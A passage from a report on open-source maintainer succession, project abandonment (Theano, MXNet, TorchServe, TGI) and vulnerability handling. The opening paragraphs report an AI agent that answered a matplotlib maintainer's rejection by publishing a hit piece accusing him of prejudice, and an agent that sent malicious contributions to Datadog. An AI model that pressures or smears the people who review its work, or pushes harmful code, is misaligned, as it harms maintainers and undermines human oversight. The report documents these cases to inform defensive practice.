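The same month, an agent called MJ Rathbun tried to shame a maintainer. It had proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, Python's main plotting library, for a task that Willison noted was labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because matplotlib requires each change to have a human who understands it. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes this as an attempt by the agent to bully its way into widely used software.

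The attempt failed, and the agent later apologised. Its anonymous operator then came forward and denied ordering or reading the post. The operator had mostly sent replies of five to ten words, and left the agent running for six days after the attack. The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down" and an order not to let humans intimidate it. In a follow-up under the same title, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person had written the post.

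Like Jigar Kumar's emails, the post was meant to make a volunteer feel at fault. But MJ Rathbun was trying to get a change merged, not to gain publishing rights, and Shambaugh had fellow maintainers to support him. A lone maintainer with Collin's difficulties might have given in.

Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, report that an AI agent sent malicious contributions to Datadog's repositories without first spending a long time building trust. None of these reports describes an agent that earned a maintainer's trust, received publishing rights and then released malware. It is still reasonable to fear this, because the XZ attacker spent more than two years on a single project, while an agent could send competent fixes to hundreds of projects at once, along with complaints from invented users.

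### Judging a would-be successor

Jia Tan could merge changes after 14 months and publish after about 17, then waited another 11 months before releasing the backdoor, so a one-year probation would not have stopped them. A probation period helps against impatient attackers like right9ctrl, but limiting what each new permission allows helps against patient ones too. The periods below are based on judgement, not research.

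| Right | Grant it after | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Sort issues and review changes | A few good contributions and some discussion of them | Security reports |
| Merge ordinary code | Six months, and a check of who they are | Build scripts, automation and binary files |
| Start a release | A year, including several releases prepared together | Final approval |
| Own the registry project or GitHub organisation | A planned handover | A second owner, so that nobody can lock everyone else out |

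Before granting merge rights, the maintainer should check what else those rights allow. In some projects, anyone who can merge can also trigger the pipeline that publishes releases.

*Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam) suggests asking whether anyone has met the person offering to help maintain a project at an event or seen them in meetings. Because agents can now write good patches, a live conversation about a difficult part of the code is worth more than another fifty patches. The maintainer can also contact the person's employer through its public address, or ask someone they both know. Many honest contributors prefer not to give their real names. They can still review and propose changes, but control over everyone's installations is a lot of power to give someone nobody can identify.

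The newcomer's work also needs checking. Freund found that no test in xz 5.6.0 used the files that hid the backdoor. A maintainer can require a test that uses each binary file, a script that recreates it, and releases built by a public pipeline instead of on the newcomer's laptop. Reading each change is not enough, because Collin himself may have committed a change by Jia Tan in which a tiny typo disabled a security feature.

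Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam wrote their alert after people with little previous involvement had emailed the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, asking to become maintainers of one. They cited urgent vulnerabilities but gave no details, and the foundation refused. Its alert advises maintainers to watch for:

- unknown people who vouch for one another;
- urgency that would mean skipping a review;
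- code that is needlessly hard to read, or unusual changes to the build;
- messages that leave the maintainer feeling guilty or inadequate.

The XZ case suggests that requests to redirect bug reports or move the project's website are also warning signs. When several warning signs appear together, the maintainer should postpone deciding whether to give the helper control and ask someone outside the project to read the emails.

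### The cost of turning help away

Genuine users also get impatient, so pressure on a maintainer to accept help proves little. Suppose, with invented figures, that one offer of help in 1,000 is malicious, and that pressure accompanies 80 per cent of malicious offers but only 5 per cent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 offers, about 51 will come with pressure, and on average fewer than one of those will be malicious. An offer that comes with pressure is about sixteen times more likely to be malicious than the average offer, yet more than 98 per cent of such offers are still honest. Pressure is therefore a good reason to grant rights more slowly, but not to refuse help altogether.

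The harm from refusing every offer of help is more predictable. Dead repositories are common, as *Weekend at Bernie's* found, while documented takeovers by a trusted newcomer are rare. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, and one successful attack on the scale of XZ could do more harm than thousands of neglected packages. Still, most small libraries are more likely to be left with nobody to fix the next flaw than to be taken over.

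Dane Springmeyer, who had maintained the JavaScript tool node-pre-gyp for nearly a decade, announced in May 2022 that he was stepping down and proposed several options for its future. OpenSauced's *The Silent Crisis in Open Source* reports that the project still took a long time to find a successor, and that overworked maintainers lack the time to vet the people who could relieve them.

AI-written proposals take up more of maintainers' time. Geerling reports in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that they have become such a nuisance that GitHub now lets projects switch off all outside proposals. Doing so also shuts out beginners who might have become maintainers in a few years. A project that uses the setting can still let people report problems and discuss fixes, and invite the most helpful of them to contribute code.

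## How often projects survive the loss of their main developers

Between a quarter and two-fifths of projects that lose their one key developer or their whole core team find a new main developer, depending heavily on how researchers decide that the old ones have gone. The best evidence shows that popular projects with one key developer lose that person modestly more often than other projects lose their whole core team. This supports a weaker claim than the one in *MALTA* (2026), a paper on measuring software abandonment, which calls a low bus factor a significant predictor of abandonment.

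### Popular projects that lost everyone

In 2019 Avelino and colleagues drew their 1,932 projects from the 500 most-starred on GitHub in each of six programming languages, counting C and C++ as one. They excluded projects that had less than two years of development or were labeled "unmaintained". They then used the authorship method at yearly intervals to identify each project's key developers, the people counted in its bus factor.

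A key developer counted as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the newest commit in the repository. By that rule, 315 projects (16 per cent) had lost all their key developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41 per cent) survived, meaning at least one new person later became a key developer. More than half of the losses (59 per cent) happened in a project's first two years, and many AI libraries are still that young.

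Projects with a bus factor of 1 made up 55 per cent of the sample and 66 per cent of the projects that lost their main developers. About one in five of them had such a loss, against one in eight of the projects with a higher bus factor. If two key developers each had a one-in-five chance of leaving, independently of each other, both would leave only one time in 25. The actual rate is higher, which suggests that colleagues often leave for shared reasons, such as the end of funding. The Point Cloud Library, which processes 3D scans, had a bus factor of 6 and more than 2,000 files. Five of its six main developers stopped committing before May 2014, and the last stopped in June 2015. The non-profit that had supported the project stopped updating its website in 2014.

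In 86 per cent of the surviving projects, only one new key developer took over, so most of these projects depended on one person again. In 52 per cent of the surviving projects, all the new key developers had contributed before the old team left. In 41 per cent they were all newcomers, and the rest had some of each.

Avelino and colleagues wrote to the new key developers and received 33 replies. Seventeen people said they stepped in because they used the software themselves, which was the most common reason. Only five mentioned wanting to keep the project alive. Twelve said that friendly and active owners had helped, which suggests that a takeover goes better when it begins before the owners disappear. The most common obstacle was lack of time (seven people), followed by lack of access to the main repository (five). Lack of access must be more common than the survey shows, because anyone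 who gave up for that reason never became a key developer and so wasn't surveyed.

### Why a larger study found far more losses

In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) studied how often projects lose their core developers and whether they attract new ones. The paper's full title calls it a myth that such a loss is a critical issue, though the journal version, *Abandonment and Resilience*, dropped the word "myth" from its title. The results are not reassuring. Among 36,464 projects, about 90 per cent had lost their whole core team, and only 27 per cent of those recovered.

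| | Avelino and colleagues, 2019 | Nourry and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| A key developer has left when | their last commit is a year older than the repository's newest | they have made no commit for a year |
| Lost all key developers | 16% | about 90% |
| Recovered, of those | 41% | 27% |
| Lost all and did not recover, of all projects | 10% | about 66% |
| Surviving projects were | younger | older |

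Both studies found that most projects don't recover from losing their main developers. Their results differ on whether older or younger projects recover more often, so a library's age is a poor guide to whether it would recover.

The two definitions of leaving give different results when all work on a project stops. Suppose Asha makes Shardline's last commit in March and nobody touches the code again. Nourry and colleagues' rule counts her as gone after a year. Avelino and colleagues' rule would count her as gone only if somebody else made a commit at least a year after hers, so it never does. Their 2019 study therefore misses many of the projects where development stopped entirely.

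That difference alone could account for the two recovery rates. Suppose the key developers of 100 projects leave. Nobody commits to 34 of the projects again, but occasional contributors are still making small changes to the other 66 a year later, and 27 of those 66 gain a new key developer. Under one rule, all 100 projects count, so the recovery rate is 27 per cent. Under the other rule, the 34 projects with no further commits are excluded, so the rate is 27 of 66, or 41 per cent.

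But the definition can't explain the whole gap in losses. Ignoring a third of the losses would lower a rate of 90 per cent to about 60, still far above 16. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of projects. A sample nineteen times as large must reach well beyond GitHub's most popular repositories, and a popular project has more users with a reason to rescue it. The 41 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for a well-known library whose repository is still receiving changes. For an obscure package several layers down in a product's dependencies, 27 per cent is a better starting point, though it may still be too high.

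### Survival and security

Neither study measured whether a project kept fixing its flaws. Someone who takes over a finished library and releases a fix for every reported vulnerability may change too little code to become a key developer under the authorship method, so the project would count as lost. It would count as surviving if a newcomer instead added features for a year and ignored every vulnerability report.

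A surviving project can also go a long time with nobody in charge. In 64 per cent of the surviving projects, the new key developer arrived within a year of the loss, but the others waited longer, sometimes more than three years. The newcomer may have started work some time before qualifying as a key developer. Even so, a flaw that became public in the second month after the loss could have stayed open for a year or more in a project that the study counts as a success. To measure the effect on security, researchers would need to track published flaws and record how long each went without a fixed release after the key developers left.

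*Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examined 750 scientific projects that an earlier study had classed as abandoned but that later showed new activity. Only 28 per cent had a sustained recovery, which required more than 100 commits after the gap and continuing work. Another 32 per cent recovered and then declined. In 11.5 per cent, the apparent revival consisted entirely of commits by bots, or of five or fewer commits before activity stopped again.

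Projects taken over by a new contributor did worse than average. Of 48 such projects, 10 had a sustained recovery and 28 declined again. The length of time a project had been inactive was a better indicator. The median gap was three months for projects with a sustained recovery, six for those that later declined and nine for those that never properly recovered. The sample favoured projects with many stars and included only those with some sign of revival, so these figures don't measure how often abandoned projects recover.

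A quiet project may also have reached a natural stopping point. The researchers found why activity stopped in 308 projects. In 156 of these, the developers had reached a stable release or another milestone, and in 91 they had left or burned out. Another 341 projects had too little evidence in their repositories to identify a cause. Any fixed time limit for calling a project abandoned will therefore misclassify many projects. In the collection from which the 750 came, a one-month limit classed all 18,030 projects with usable dates as abandoned, while a three-year limit classed 8,010 as abandoned.

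### How one departure can affect many libraries

These studies treat each project separately, but one person often maintains several libraries that depend on one another. *Modeling interconnected social and technical risks in open source software ecosystems* (Schueller and Wachs, 2024) simulates what happens when such a person leaves, using libraries written in Rust, a programming language whose package registry has unusually complete records. Rust's 100 most downloaded libraries had only 59 different people as their most active contributors.

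The model gives each library a working level *s* between 0 and 1, and a risk of failure *F*:

*s* = √(*c* × *d*)

*F* = 1 − *s*

Here *c* is the share of the library's commits over the past year that came from people who are still active. The other term, *d*, is the average working level of the packages it directly depends on, or 1 if it has none. "Failure" covers any bug, vulnerability or breakage that a library could pass on. The simulation runs as follows:

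1. Set every library's working level to 1.
2. Remove one developer, which lowers *c* for every library that person worked on.
3. Recalculate *s* for all libraries. Each fall lowers *d* for the libraries that depend on the affected one, so repeat until the numbers stop changing. For Rust this took about 20 rounds.
4. Multiply each library's *F* by its share of all downloads and add up the results. The total is the developer's impact.
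5. Put the developer back and remove the next one.

Suppose Lena made 64 per cent of the commits to library A, none to B and 19 per cent to C. A has no dependencies, B depends on A, and C depends on both.

| Library | *c* | *d* | Working level *s* | Risk of failure *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 1 | 0.60 | 40% |
| B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 23% |
| C | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 25% |

B is at risk even though Lena never worked on it. C is affected both by the loss of her work and by the problems in A and B. If the three libraries receive 50, 30 and 20 per cent of downloads, Lena's impact is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.23 + 0.20 × 0.25, or about 0.32, which is the risk of failure for a randomly chosen download.

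Schueller and Wachs ran the calculation with Rust's dependencies as they stood on 1 January 2022 and the commits from the year before. Ten people accounted for 43 per cent of the summed impact of all developers. Two of the ten most important libraries in the model, "rand" and "syn", weren't among the top 100 when ranked simply by how many libraries rely on them.

In their 2022 preprint, Schueller and Wachs then tested where extra help would reduce risk most by adding one developer to each of the highest-ranked libraries. Averaged over the range from one to 100 added developers, total risk fell by 45 per cent when they chose libraries by the model's own ranking, 44 per cent by downloads, 28 per cent by number of dependent libraries and 2 per cent by GitHub stars. The model's ranking had an advantage because they used the same model to measure the results. A sponsor could apparently do almost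 as well by choosing the most downloaded libraries, but stars would be a poor guide.

### How far to trust the simulation

Schueller and Wachs acknowledge that they didn't test their rankings of developers against real departures. The rankings are still more useful than the model's percentages, which rest on some severe assumptions. If Lena had written all of A, its working level would fall to zero when she left, and B and C would be certain to follow, but a stable library can keep working for years after its author leaves. The model can also understate danger because it averages over dependencies. A library with nine healthy dependencies and one that has failed completely gets a risk of only 5 per cent, even if it can't run without the failed one.

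Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, employed many of the core developers of the Rust programming language and laid off many of them in the summer of 2020. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) found that 20 weeks later, the numbers of new repositories and new developers were each more than 20 per cent below the level expected from the earlier trend, but departures and abandoned projects had not risen significantly.

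The layoffs therefore reduced growth without causing the widespread failures that a simulation might predict. Developers who lose a job can keep contributing from the next one, but the simulation removes them permanently. Twenty weeks is also too short to show slow neglect. Rust developers who took part in the research for *Core Developer Turnover in the Rust Package Ecosystem* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless widely agreed that turnover can affect a project's stability, and wanted prompt notice of trouble in the packages they depend on.

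### What it would take to run the model on AI packages

Most AI libraries are on PyPI, so an analyst could apply the same equations to Python data. The analysis should cover the whole registry, because AI libraries depend on many general-purpose packages. Tsakpinis and colleagues needed about five days to collect the dependencies and repository details for their study of PyPI. An analyst would also need to collect commit histories and handle several problems in the data.

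- **Optional dependencies.** An AI library may list dozens of add-ons for particular models or databases. If the analyst counts them all, the average will hide the failure of a package that the library can't run without.
- **Missing repositories.** The model needs each package's commits, but *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) notes that maintainers often leave out the link to their code. The gap is small among the most influential packages. Tsakpinis and colleagues had to exclude only 26 for this reason.
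- **Duplicate identities.** *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) found that 64 per cent of 190 million projects appeared to have a single developer, and that the share rose to 84 per cent after merging duplicate names and addresses. Without this step, the model would remove one of a person's identities and leave the others at work. Commits by AI agents need an owner too.
- **Download counts.** PyPI has withdrawn its own official statistics because of doubts about their reliability. The analyst could run the model once with counts from another service and once with equal weights, and trust only the results that appear in both.

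The most informative run for AI would remove all of one company's contributors at once. The equations already allow this, and the results would show which libraries outside the company are most exposed if it stops paying those contributors. The analyst would first have to identify contributors' employers. Some important dependencies, such as Nvidia's graphics drivers, would still be missing because they don't come from PyPI.

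The model would need to be tested on past data before anyone used its results to allocate money. An analyst could take the data from 2022, find key developers who left over the next two years, and check whether the libraries with the highest predicted risk were slower to fix published flaws.

### Health indicators without context

Simpler indicators are much easier to collect, and many dashboards combine them into a health score. Yehudi and colleagues tested whether single indicators could identify lasting projects among the 38 they followed for a year. They surveyed project leaders three times and collected GitHub data on commits, contributors, response times, licences and codes of conduct.

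No indicator separated the long-lived projects from the new ones. Three projects with about 300 commits each during the study had started in 2002, 2015 and 2019. About two-thirds of the projects had contributor guidelines, which were as common among new projects as among old ones. Some of the oldest projects had no direct grant funding. GitHub's "community" score fell for some repositories whose relevant files hadn't changed.

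The study shows that a project can last without scoring well on these indicators. It doesn't show that the indicators are useless as warnings, because the researchers had no failures to study and used age as a substitute for survival. They also didn't calculate bus factors, and they left out the elephant factor because it was hard to assess and unlikely to suit small research projects. A sudden change in one project's indicators can still be informative to someone who knows the reason for it, since a fall in commits might mean that the only developer has left or that the software is finished.

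In the surveys, about half of project leaders expected the community to keep the work going if they could no longer maintain their projects, which is more optimistic than either measured recovery rate.

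## How AI libraries have been abandoned, and how to tell

Theano, Apache MXNet, TorchServe and Text Generation Inference (TGI) were all well-known AI libraries whose maintainers stopped work on them between 2017 and 2026. TorchServe's maintainers gave no reason in their notice. The maintainers of the other three said that other libraries now did the job better, and none mentioned losing a key developer. Being overtaken is a common reason for closing a project. *MALTA* summarises a survey of archived GitHub projects by Xia and colleagues, who found that developers most often stopped because alternatives had overtaken the project or because it had turned into a successor.

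| | Maintained by | What ended, and when | Warning | Successor | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theano | Mila, a university laboratory | Development, after version 1.0 in November 2017 | One year of minimal maintenance | PyTensor, a fork | Only in the fork |
| Apache MXNet | Contributors from several organisations, under a foundation | The whole project, in September 2023 | Three months | None named | None |
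| TorchServe | Amazon and Meta | All maintenance, by March 2025 | None | None named | None planned |
| TGI | Hugging Face | New features in December 2025, all changes in March 2026 | Three months | vLLM, SGLang and others | None, with one published flaw open |

### Theano and its fork

Theano let researchers write mathematical expressions in Python and compute them quickly on large arrays of numbers, so it became an early favourite for neural networks. It came from Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. In September 2017 Theano's main developer, Pascal Lamblin, and Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, emailed users to say that development would end after version 1.0. Synced's *RIP Theano* (2017) reported that they promised a year of minimal maintenance and were stopping because they no longer saw supporting Theano as their best way to help new research. By then Google was backing TensorFlow,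 and Meta (then Facebook) was backing PyTorch.

Theano 1.0.0 came out on 16 November 2017. *Announcing Theano 1.0.0* (Bocco, 2017) lists the end of development first among the release's highlights.

PyMC, a library for Bayesian statistics, depended on Theano, so its developers forked Theano to keep the code maintained. The fork is now called PyTensor, and a notice at the top of Theano's repository page directs visitors to it. In the 2019 survey by Avelino and colleagues, people who rescued a project also did so most often because they used it themselves. The fork helped people who had built neural networks with Theano less, since most of them needed to rewrite their code for another framework anyway.

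### MXNet under a foundation

MXNet was a framework for training neural networks and a rival to TensorFlow and PyTorch. Amazon chose it as its preferred framework in 2016. MXNet entered the incubator of the Apache Software Foundation in January 2017. The foundation is a non-profit that gives open-source projects a legal home and a set of rules but doesn't pay people to write the code. Its board made MXNet a full project more than five years later, on 21 September 2022, then voted unanimously on 20 September 2023 to terminate it for inactivity.

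The board minutes in Apache Software Foundation's *MXNet* show the project's decline. In October 2022 it reported 193 commits by 15 people over the previous quarter. In March 2023 it reported 30 commits by 5 people, and in June it reported four proposed changes in three months. All three reports listed 87 committers, Apache's term for people who can accept changes, but at least 82 of them had contributed no code in the quarter before the March report. Apache committers normally keep their status when they stop contributing, so the number rarely falls.

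According to the March report, the unnamed "main contributing groups" had gradually disengaged. On 21 June 2023, Sheng Zha, the project's chair, opened a public discussion with three options: find enough people to carry on, find a new purpose, or retire (szha (2023), in *[RFC] Future of Apache MXNet*). One user replied that MXNet could run models too big for their graphics card under PyTorch or TensorFlow. They wanted to help but wrote, "I lack skills." In a roll call, 21 of the 51 management committee members had answered, but that still didn't produce enough people to do the work.

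Users who followed that discussion had three months' warning, more than those who looked only at Apache MXNet's repository, where a contributor was still asking for a retirement notice on 27 October, five weeks after the vote. The repository became read-only on 17 November. The Apache Software Foundation offers to link to any fork from its *Apache MXNet* page, which lists none.

Joining a foundation settled who owned the name and who could make decisions, but it did not replace the organisations that supplied most of the work.

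### TorchServe's undated notice

TorchServe runs PyTorch models in response to requests sent over a network. Amazon and Meta operated it jointly, according to SourcePulse. By early March 2025, its maintainers had added a notice headed "Limited Maintenance". The heading was misleading, because the notice in PyTorch's *TorchServe* documentation states that no updates, bug fixes or security patches are planned and that vulnerabilities may not be addressed.

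A user called ily666666 (2025) posted *Why is TorchServe No Longer Actively Maintained?* on 3 March, asking for the reason and a recommended replacement. No one in the ten replies on the page claimed to speak for the project. A developer and a contributor from LitServe, a similar tool, recommended it. Another user listed eleven alternatives but was still looking for one with the same features. Someone else complained that the notice had no date, so they had to look up the last release, from September 2024, to judge how long the project had been neglected.

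The maintainers archived TorchServe's repository on 7 August 2025, at least five months after security fixes had stopped, so anyone who relied on GitHub's archived label found out late. The project had fixed serious problems before. Version 0.11.0 closed a way to bypass TorchServe's list of approved download addresses, according to OSV, a database of known flaws. Users now have to fix any similar flaw themselves or move to another tool.

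### Two flaws in Text Generation Inference

TGI, the program whose licence Hugging Face tightened and later relaxed, runs language models on servers. Spheron's *Migrate from Hugging Face TGI to vLLM or SGLang on GPU Cloud* (2026) says that "maintenance mode" was announced in December 2025 and the repository was archived on 21 March 2026. Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference* recommends vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and MLX as replacements, and states that Hugging Face contributes to such engines. The page also says that minor bug fixes are accepted, but nobody can submit them to the archived repository because it is read-only.

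One company's decision ended work on TGI, even though the project did not depend on one programmer. In an undated snapshot, Ecosyste.ms counted 23 people who had committed code in the previous year. The most active of them made about 22 per cent of the commits (a distribution score of 0.781), so the bus factor for that year was at least 3 by the commit-share method.

Two flaws in TGI's image fetching show what archiving changed. TGI can fetch an image from a web address that a user includes in a request. OSV (2026) published one of the flaws on 2 February 2026, before the archiving. It let an attacker exhaust the server's memory and bandwidth, and version 3.3.7 fixed it.

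The second flaw appeared on 16 July, almost four months after the archiving. TGI doesn't check whether the image address points inside the operator's network, so an attacker who hasn't logged in can make the server send requests to internal systems, including the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-63086* (2026) lists 3.3.7, the last version, as affected and gives no fixed version.

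Some of the published advice about this flaw is wrong. CraftedSignal (2026) tells users to upgrade past version 3.3.7, but no later version exists. VulnCheck's *text-generation-inference 3.3.7 SSRF via fetch_image in multimodal chat completions* describes the flaw as affecting versions "through 3.3.7", but lists only earlier versions as affected. A scanner using that list would mark 3.3.7 as safe. CraftedSignal's other main suggestion, to block the server's outgoing connections to private addresses, does work without a new release.

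The flaw is of medium severity, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-63086* (2026) recorded no known exploitation as of 28 November. Even so, abandoned server software deserves more concern than an abandoned library like Theano, because strangers can often send requests to a server, while Theano mostly runs code that its own users wrote.

Closing a project doesn't remove it from users' machines. PyTorch keeps TorchServe's existing releases available, and Apache keeps MXNet's in an archive. TGI's star count even rose from 10,857 to 10,878 between July and November 2026, according to Enterprise DNA. New stars show that people are still finding the project, but they don't measure how many people still run it.

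### Leaders who left without ending the project

The managers Michael McLay met in 1994 worried about what would happen to Python without Guido van Rossum. In July 2018, van Rossum gave up the role of final decision-maker after a bitter argument over new syntax and declined to name a successor. Python's core developers debated what to do for months, then chose to elect a council of five, whose first members included van Rossum. New versions of Python came out every October from 2019 to 2025.

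PyTorch faced a similar change in November 2025, when Soumith Chintala, who had co-created it and led it at Meta, left the company. Version 2.10 followed early in 2026, but that is weak evidence of how the project coped, since much of the work on it probably came before he left. Still, PyTorch was well placed to cope, because its 43 most active contributors had together made half of its commits up to 2022, and his departure did not by itself end the salaries of the others.

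Python and PyTorch each lost a prominent person but kept many others who knew the code. MXNet, by contrast, had dozens of people who could approve changes but hardly anyone making them.

### What each sign can miss

GitHub's archived label is the clearest sign of abandonment because an owner has to apply it deliberately, but it often comes late or not at all. Theano's repository isn't archived, although Mila announced the end of development in 2017. *Which agent tools have stopped shipping*, from StillShipping, a site that rates tools for AI agents every night, counted 27 dead tools among 345 on 13 September 2026. Only nine of the 27 had archived repositories. The site had changed its verdict on 29 tools since the start of August, so an annual check could easily miss a closure.

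The date of the last commit is also easy to check, but a finished library can look abandoned. Many of the pauses that Malviya Thakur and colleagues studied followed a stable release or another milestone.

Automated commits can make an abandoned library look maintained. A bot that merges its own weekly updates can keep the last commit recent long after every maintainer has left. Liu, Zhang and Zou (2024), in *Understanding Open Source Contributor Profiles in Popular Machine Learning Libraries*, studied six libraries, including Theano and MXNet. After discarding every account that GitHub labelled as a bot or an organisation, they checked the remaining names by hand and found nine more bots, among them theano-bot and mxnet-label-bot.

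Unanswered issues are better evidence that nobody is maintaining a library, provided people are still reporting problems. A small, finished library may have no open issues to answer. Enterprise DNA put the wait for a first reply on TGI at 362 days, but that partly reflects the repository's closure, since nobody can reply in an archived repository. Closing old proposals doesn't prove that a project is healthy either. In MXNet's March 2023 report, closed proposals had risen by 440 per cent in a quarter, from 5 to 27, while commits had fallen by 76 per cent, so somebody may just have been clearing the backlog.

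An overdue security fix is the sign of abandonment most closely tied to harm. Readers can check for one by looking up the library's published security flaws and seeing whether each has a fixed version and how long the fix took. This works only if someone has looked for flaws and published what they found. A library with no published flaws may be sound, or it may have too few users for anyone to have examined it.

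Combining the signs of abandonment into one score can hide the important one. Four days after its maintainers archived it, TorchServe scored 4.1 out of 10 on OpenSSF's Scorecard, according to Ecosyste.ms. That included 0 for maintenance but 9 for code review, which no longer helps a project with no new changes to review.

The difference between a finished library and an abandoned one is whether someone would act if a problem arose. A recent reply from a person to a bug report is good evidence that someone would, as is a release that supports the newest version of Python. If there is neither, users can ask the maintainers whether they still fix security flaws. A clear answer that they fix security flaws but nothing else is much more reassuring than a steady stream of bot commits.

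### How MALTA scores a project

*MALTA* turns these signs into three scores between 0 and 1. It compares a project's activity over 24 months with its activity over the following 18.

The Development Activity Score (DAS) measures whether commits have slowed and how long ago the last one was:

DAS = min(1, recent commit rate ÷ earlier commit rate) × e^(−*d*/180)

Here *d* is the number of days since the last commit that did more than edit documentation or merge other work. A project with no such commit for 180 days can score at most 0.37.

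The Maintainer Responsiveness Score (MRS) covers the changes that people proposed during the later period:

MRS = *R* × (1 − *T*/180) × (1 − *A*/180)

*R* is the share of proposals that maintainers accepted or closed, *T* is the median number of days they took, and *A* is the median age in days of the proposals still open. Anything over 180 days counts as 180.

The Repository Metadata Viability Score (RMVS) averages four figures: stars, forks, watchers and open issues, with open issues counting against the project. An archived repository keeps only 30 per cent of this score. The total is out of 100:

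Total = 100 × (0.55 × DAS + 0.35 × MRS + 0.10 × RMVS)

If nobody proposed a change, the calculation normally leaves out MRS and scales up the other two weights. A total below 40 means high risk, and 60 or more means low risk.

Suppose Shardline averaged ten commits a month for two years and five a month for the next eighteen months, and its last commit was 90 days ago. Its DAS is 0.5 × 0.61, or 0.30. Asha dealt with 15 of 20 proposals, typically in 36 days, and the other five have been waiting for 90 days. The MRS is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.30. With an RMVS of 0.5, the total score is 32, which falls in the band MALTA calls "probable abandonment". That is a harsh rating for a project whose maintainer deals with most proposals within weeks.

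A finished library scores even lower. With no commits in the later period, its DAS is 0, and if nobody proposed a change either, its total can't exceed 10 ÷ 65, or about 15 out of 100. MALTA classes that as "effective abandonment", however good the code is. A project with no people left could still score well if a bot keeps proposing updates and merging them automatically, because both DAS and MRS would stay high. The study's description of excluded commits doesn't mention bots.

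### What the 62.2 per cent figure means

The study applied these scores to 11,047 packages with GitHub repositories from two releases of Debian, a Linux distribution. The data included 1.7 million commits and 4.2 million proposed changes. The researchers compared the results with version lag, a common measure of how far a package is behind the newest version of its source project.

Of the 9,918 packages rated low risk by version lag, MALTA rated 6,167 (62.2 per cent) as high risk. MALTA rated only 17.7 per cent of the 249 packages furthest behind as high risk. A large lag is often a sign that a project is active, because a package can fall behind only if someone is publishing new versions.

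The 62.2 per cent figure probably overstates how many of these packages are abandoned. The researchers found no commit history before the evaluation date for 3,056 packages, and treated each as if its last commit had been ten years earlier. A project with no history may be abandoned, or its developers may work somewhere else. The published medians imply that at least 2,614 of the 6,167 high-risk packages had this ten-year value. If all of those lacked commit history, leaving them out would lower the share to about 49 per cent and the reported average time since the last commit from 2,019 days to roughly 800.

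The researchers also tested the scores on 628 archived repositories, after removing the archived label from the calculation. MALTA rated 90.9 per cent of them as high risk, but it also rated 55.3 per cent of the unarchived repositories as high risk. Some of those must be abandoned projects that nobody has labelled, and others are probably finished, but the score can't distinguish between them.

Commit activity alone (DAS) did better than the combined score. DAS ranked a randomly chosen active package above a declining one 80 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the combined score and 50 per cent for guessing. In the test on archived repositories, DAS scored 74 per cent and the combined score, calculated without the archived label, scored 69 per cent. Someone with limited time should therefore look at recent commits by people before calculating a more complex score.

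The scores also don't account for the protection that Debian's packagers give its users. The study didn't cover PyPI, which has no such packagers, so the share there could be higher or lower.

### Why being up to date can be false comfort

A team running TGI 3.3.7 has the newest version, so its version lag is zero. The lag will stay at zero because there will be no newer version, but the flaw published in July 2026 remains open. A team three versions behind on vLLM might look worse in a report, but it can probably fix its known flaws by upgrading. MALTA calls the vLLM team's problem resolvable lag and the TGI team's problem terminal lag, which no update can remove.

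An abandoned package may seem to be the least troublesome one in a product, because automatic update tools usually alert developers when a new version appears, and an abandoned package has none. Developers can correct for this by recording the date of each package's newest release beside its version number, and by checking any package that has gone a year without a release. Many will turn out to be complete rather than abandoned. For the others, the team will have time to find a replacement before a serious flaw forces it to.

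## How a small team copes with vulnerability reports

A library with active maintainers can still leave its users exposed if reports of flaws arrive faster than they can be handled. AI tools made this much more likely in 2026 by finding large numbers of flaws. One example is curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks. It isn't an AI library, but its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed figures about the reports it receives.

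### From a report to a safe user

People who find a flaw normally tell the maintainers privately, so that the maintainers can fix it before attackers learn about it. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's seven-person security team handled such reports. (A CVE is a numbered public record of a flaw.) Someone replied within an hour on average. Several members then checked the claim, which took hours to days, and they dismissed most reports. If the flaw was real, they agreed on its severity with the reporter and wrote a patch.

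The curl team added fixes for minor flaws to the public code without mentioning security, but held back fixes for serious flaws until about 48 hours before a release. It warned Linux distributions a week ahead, then published the new version and the CVE on the same day. Curl normally had a release every eight weeks, so a fix for a minor flaw could wait up to 56 days.

In a smaller project, one person's absence can stop several of these steps.

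| Step | Work | If one person is away |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Read the report and answer it | Stops if nobody else reads the mailbox |
| Confirmation | Reproduce the flaw and judge its severity | Stops if nobody else understands that code |
| Fix | Write a patch and a test | Slows down, though an outsider can help |
| Review | Have a second person check the patch | Stops in a team of two |
| Release | Build and publish a new version | Stops if that person has the only publishing account |
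| Notice | Tell users which versions are affected | Can go ahead without any maintainer |
| Installation | Upgrade | Each user can do this once a release exists |

At Shardline, no one confirms vulnerability reports when Asha is away, and no one releases fixes when Ben is away. The notice can still be published, however, and if that happens while an earlier step is stalled, attackers learn about the flaw before users have a fix to install.

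### Reaching a maintainer

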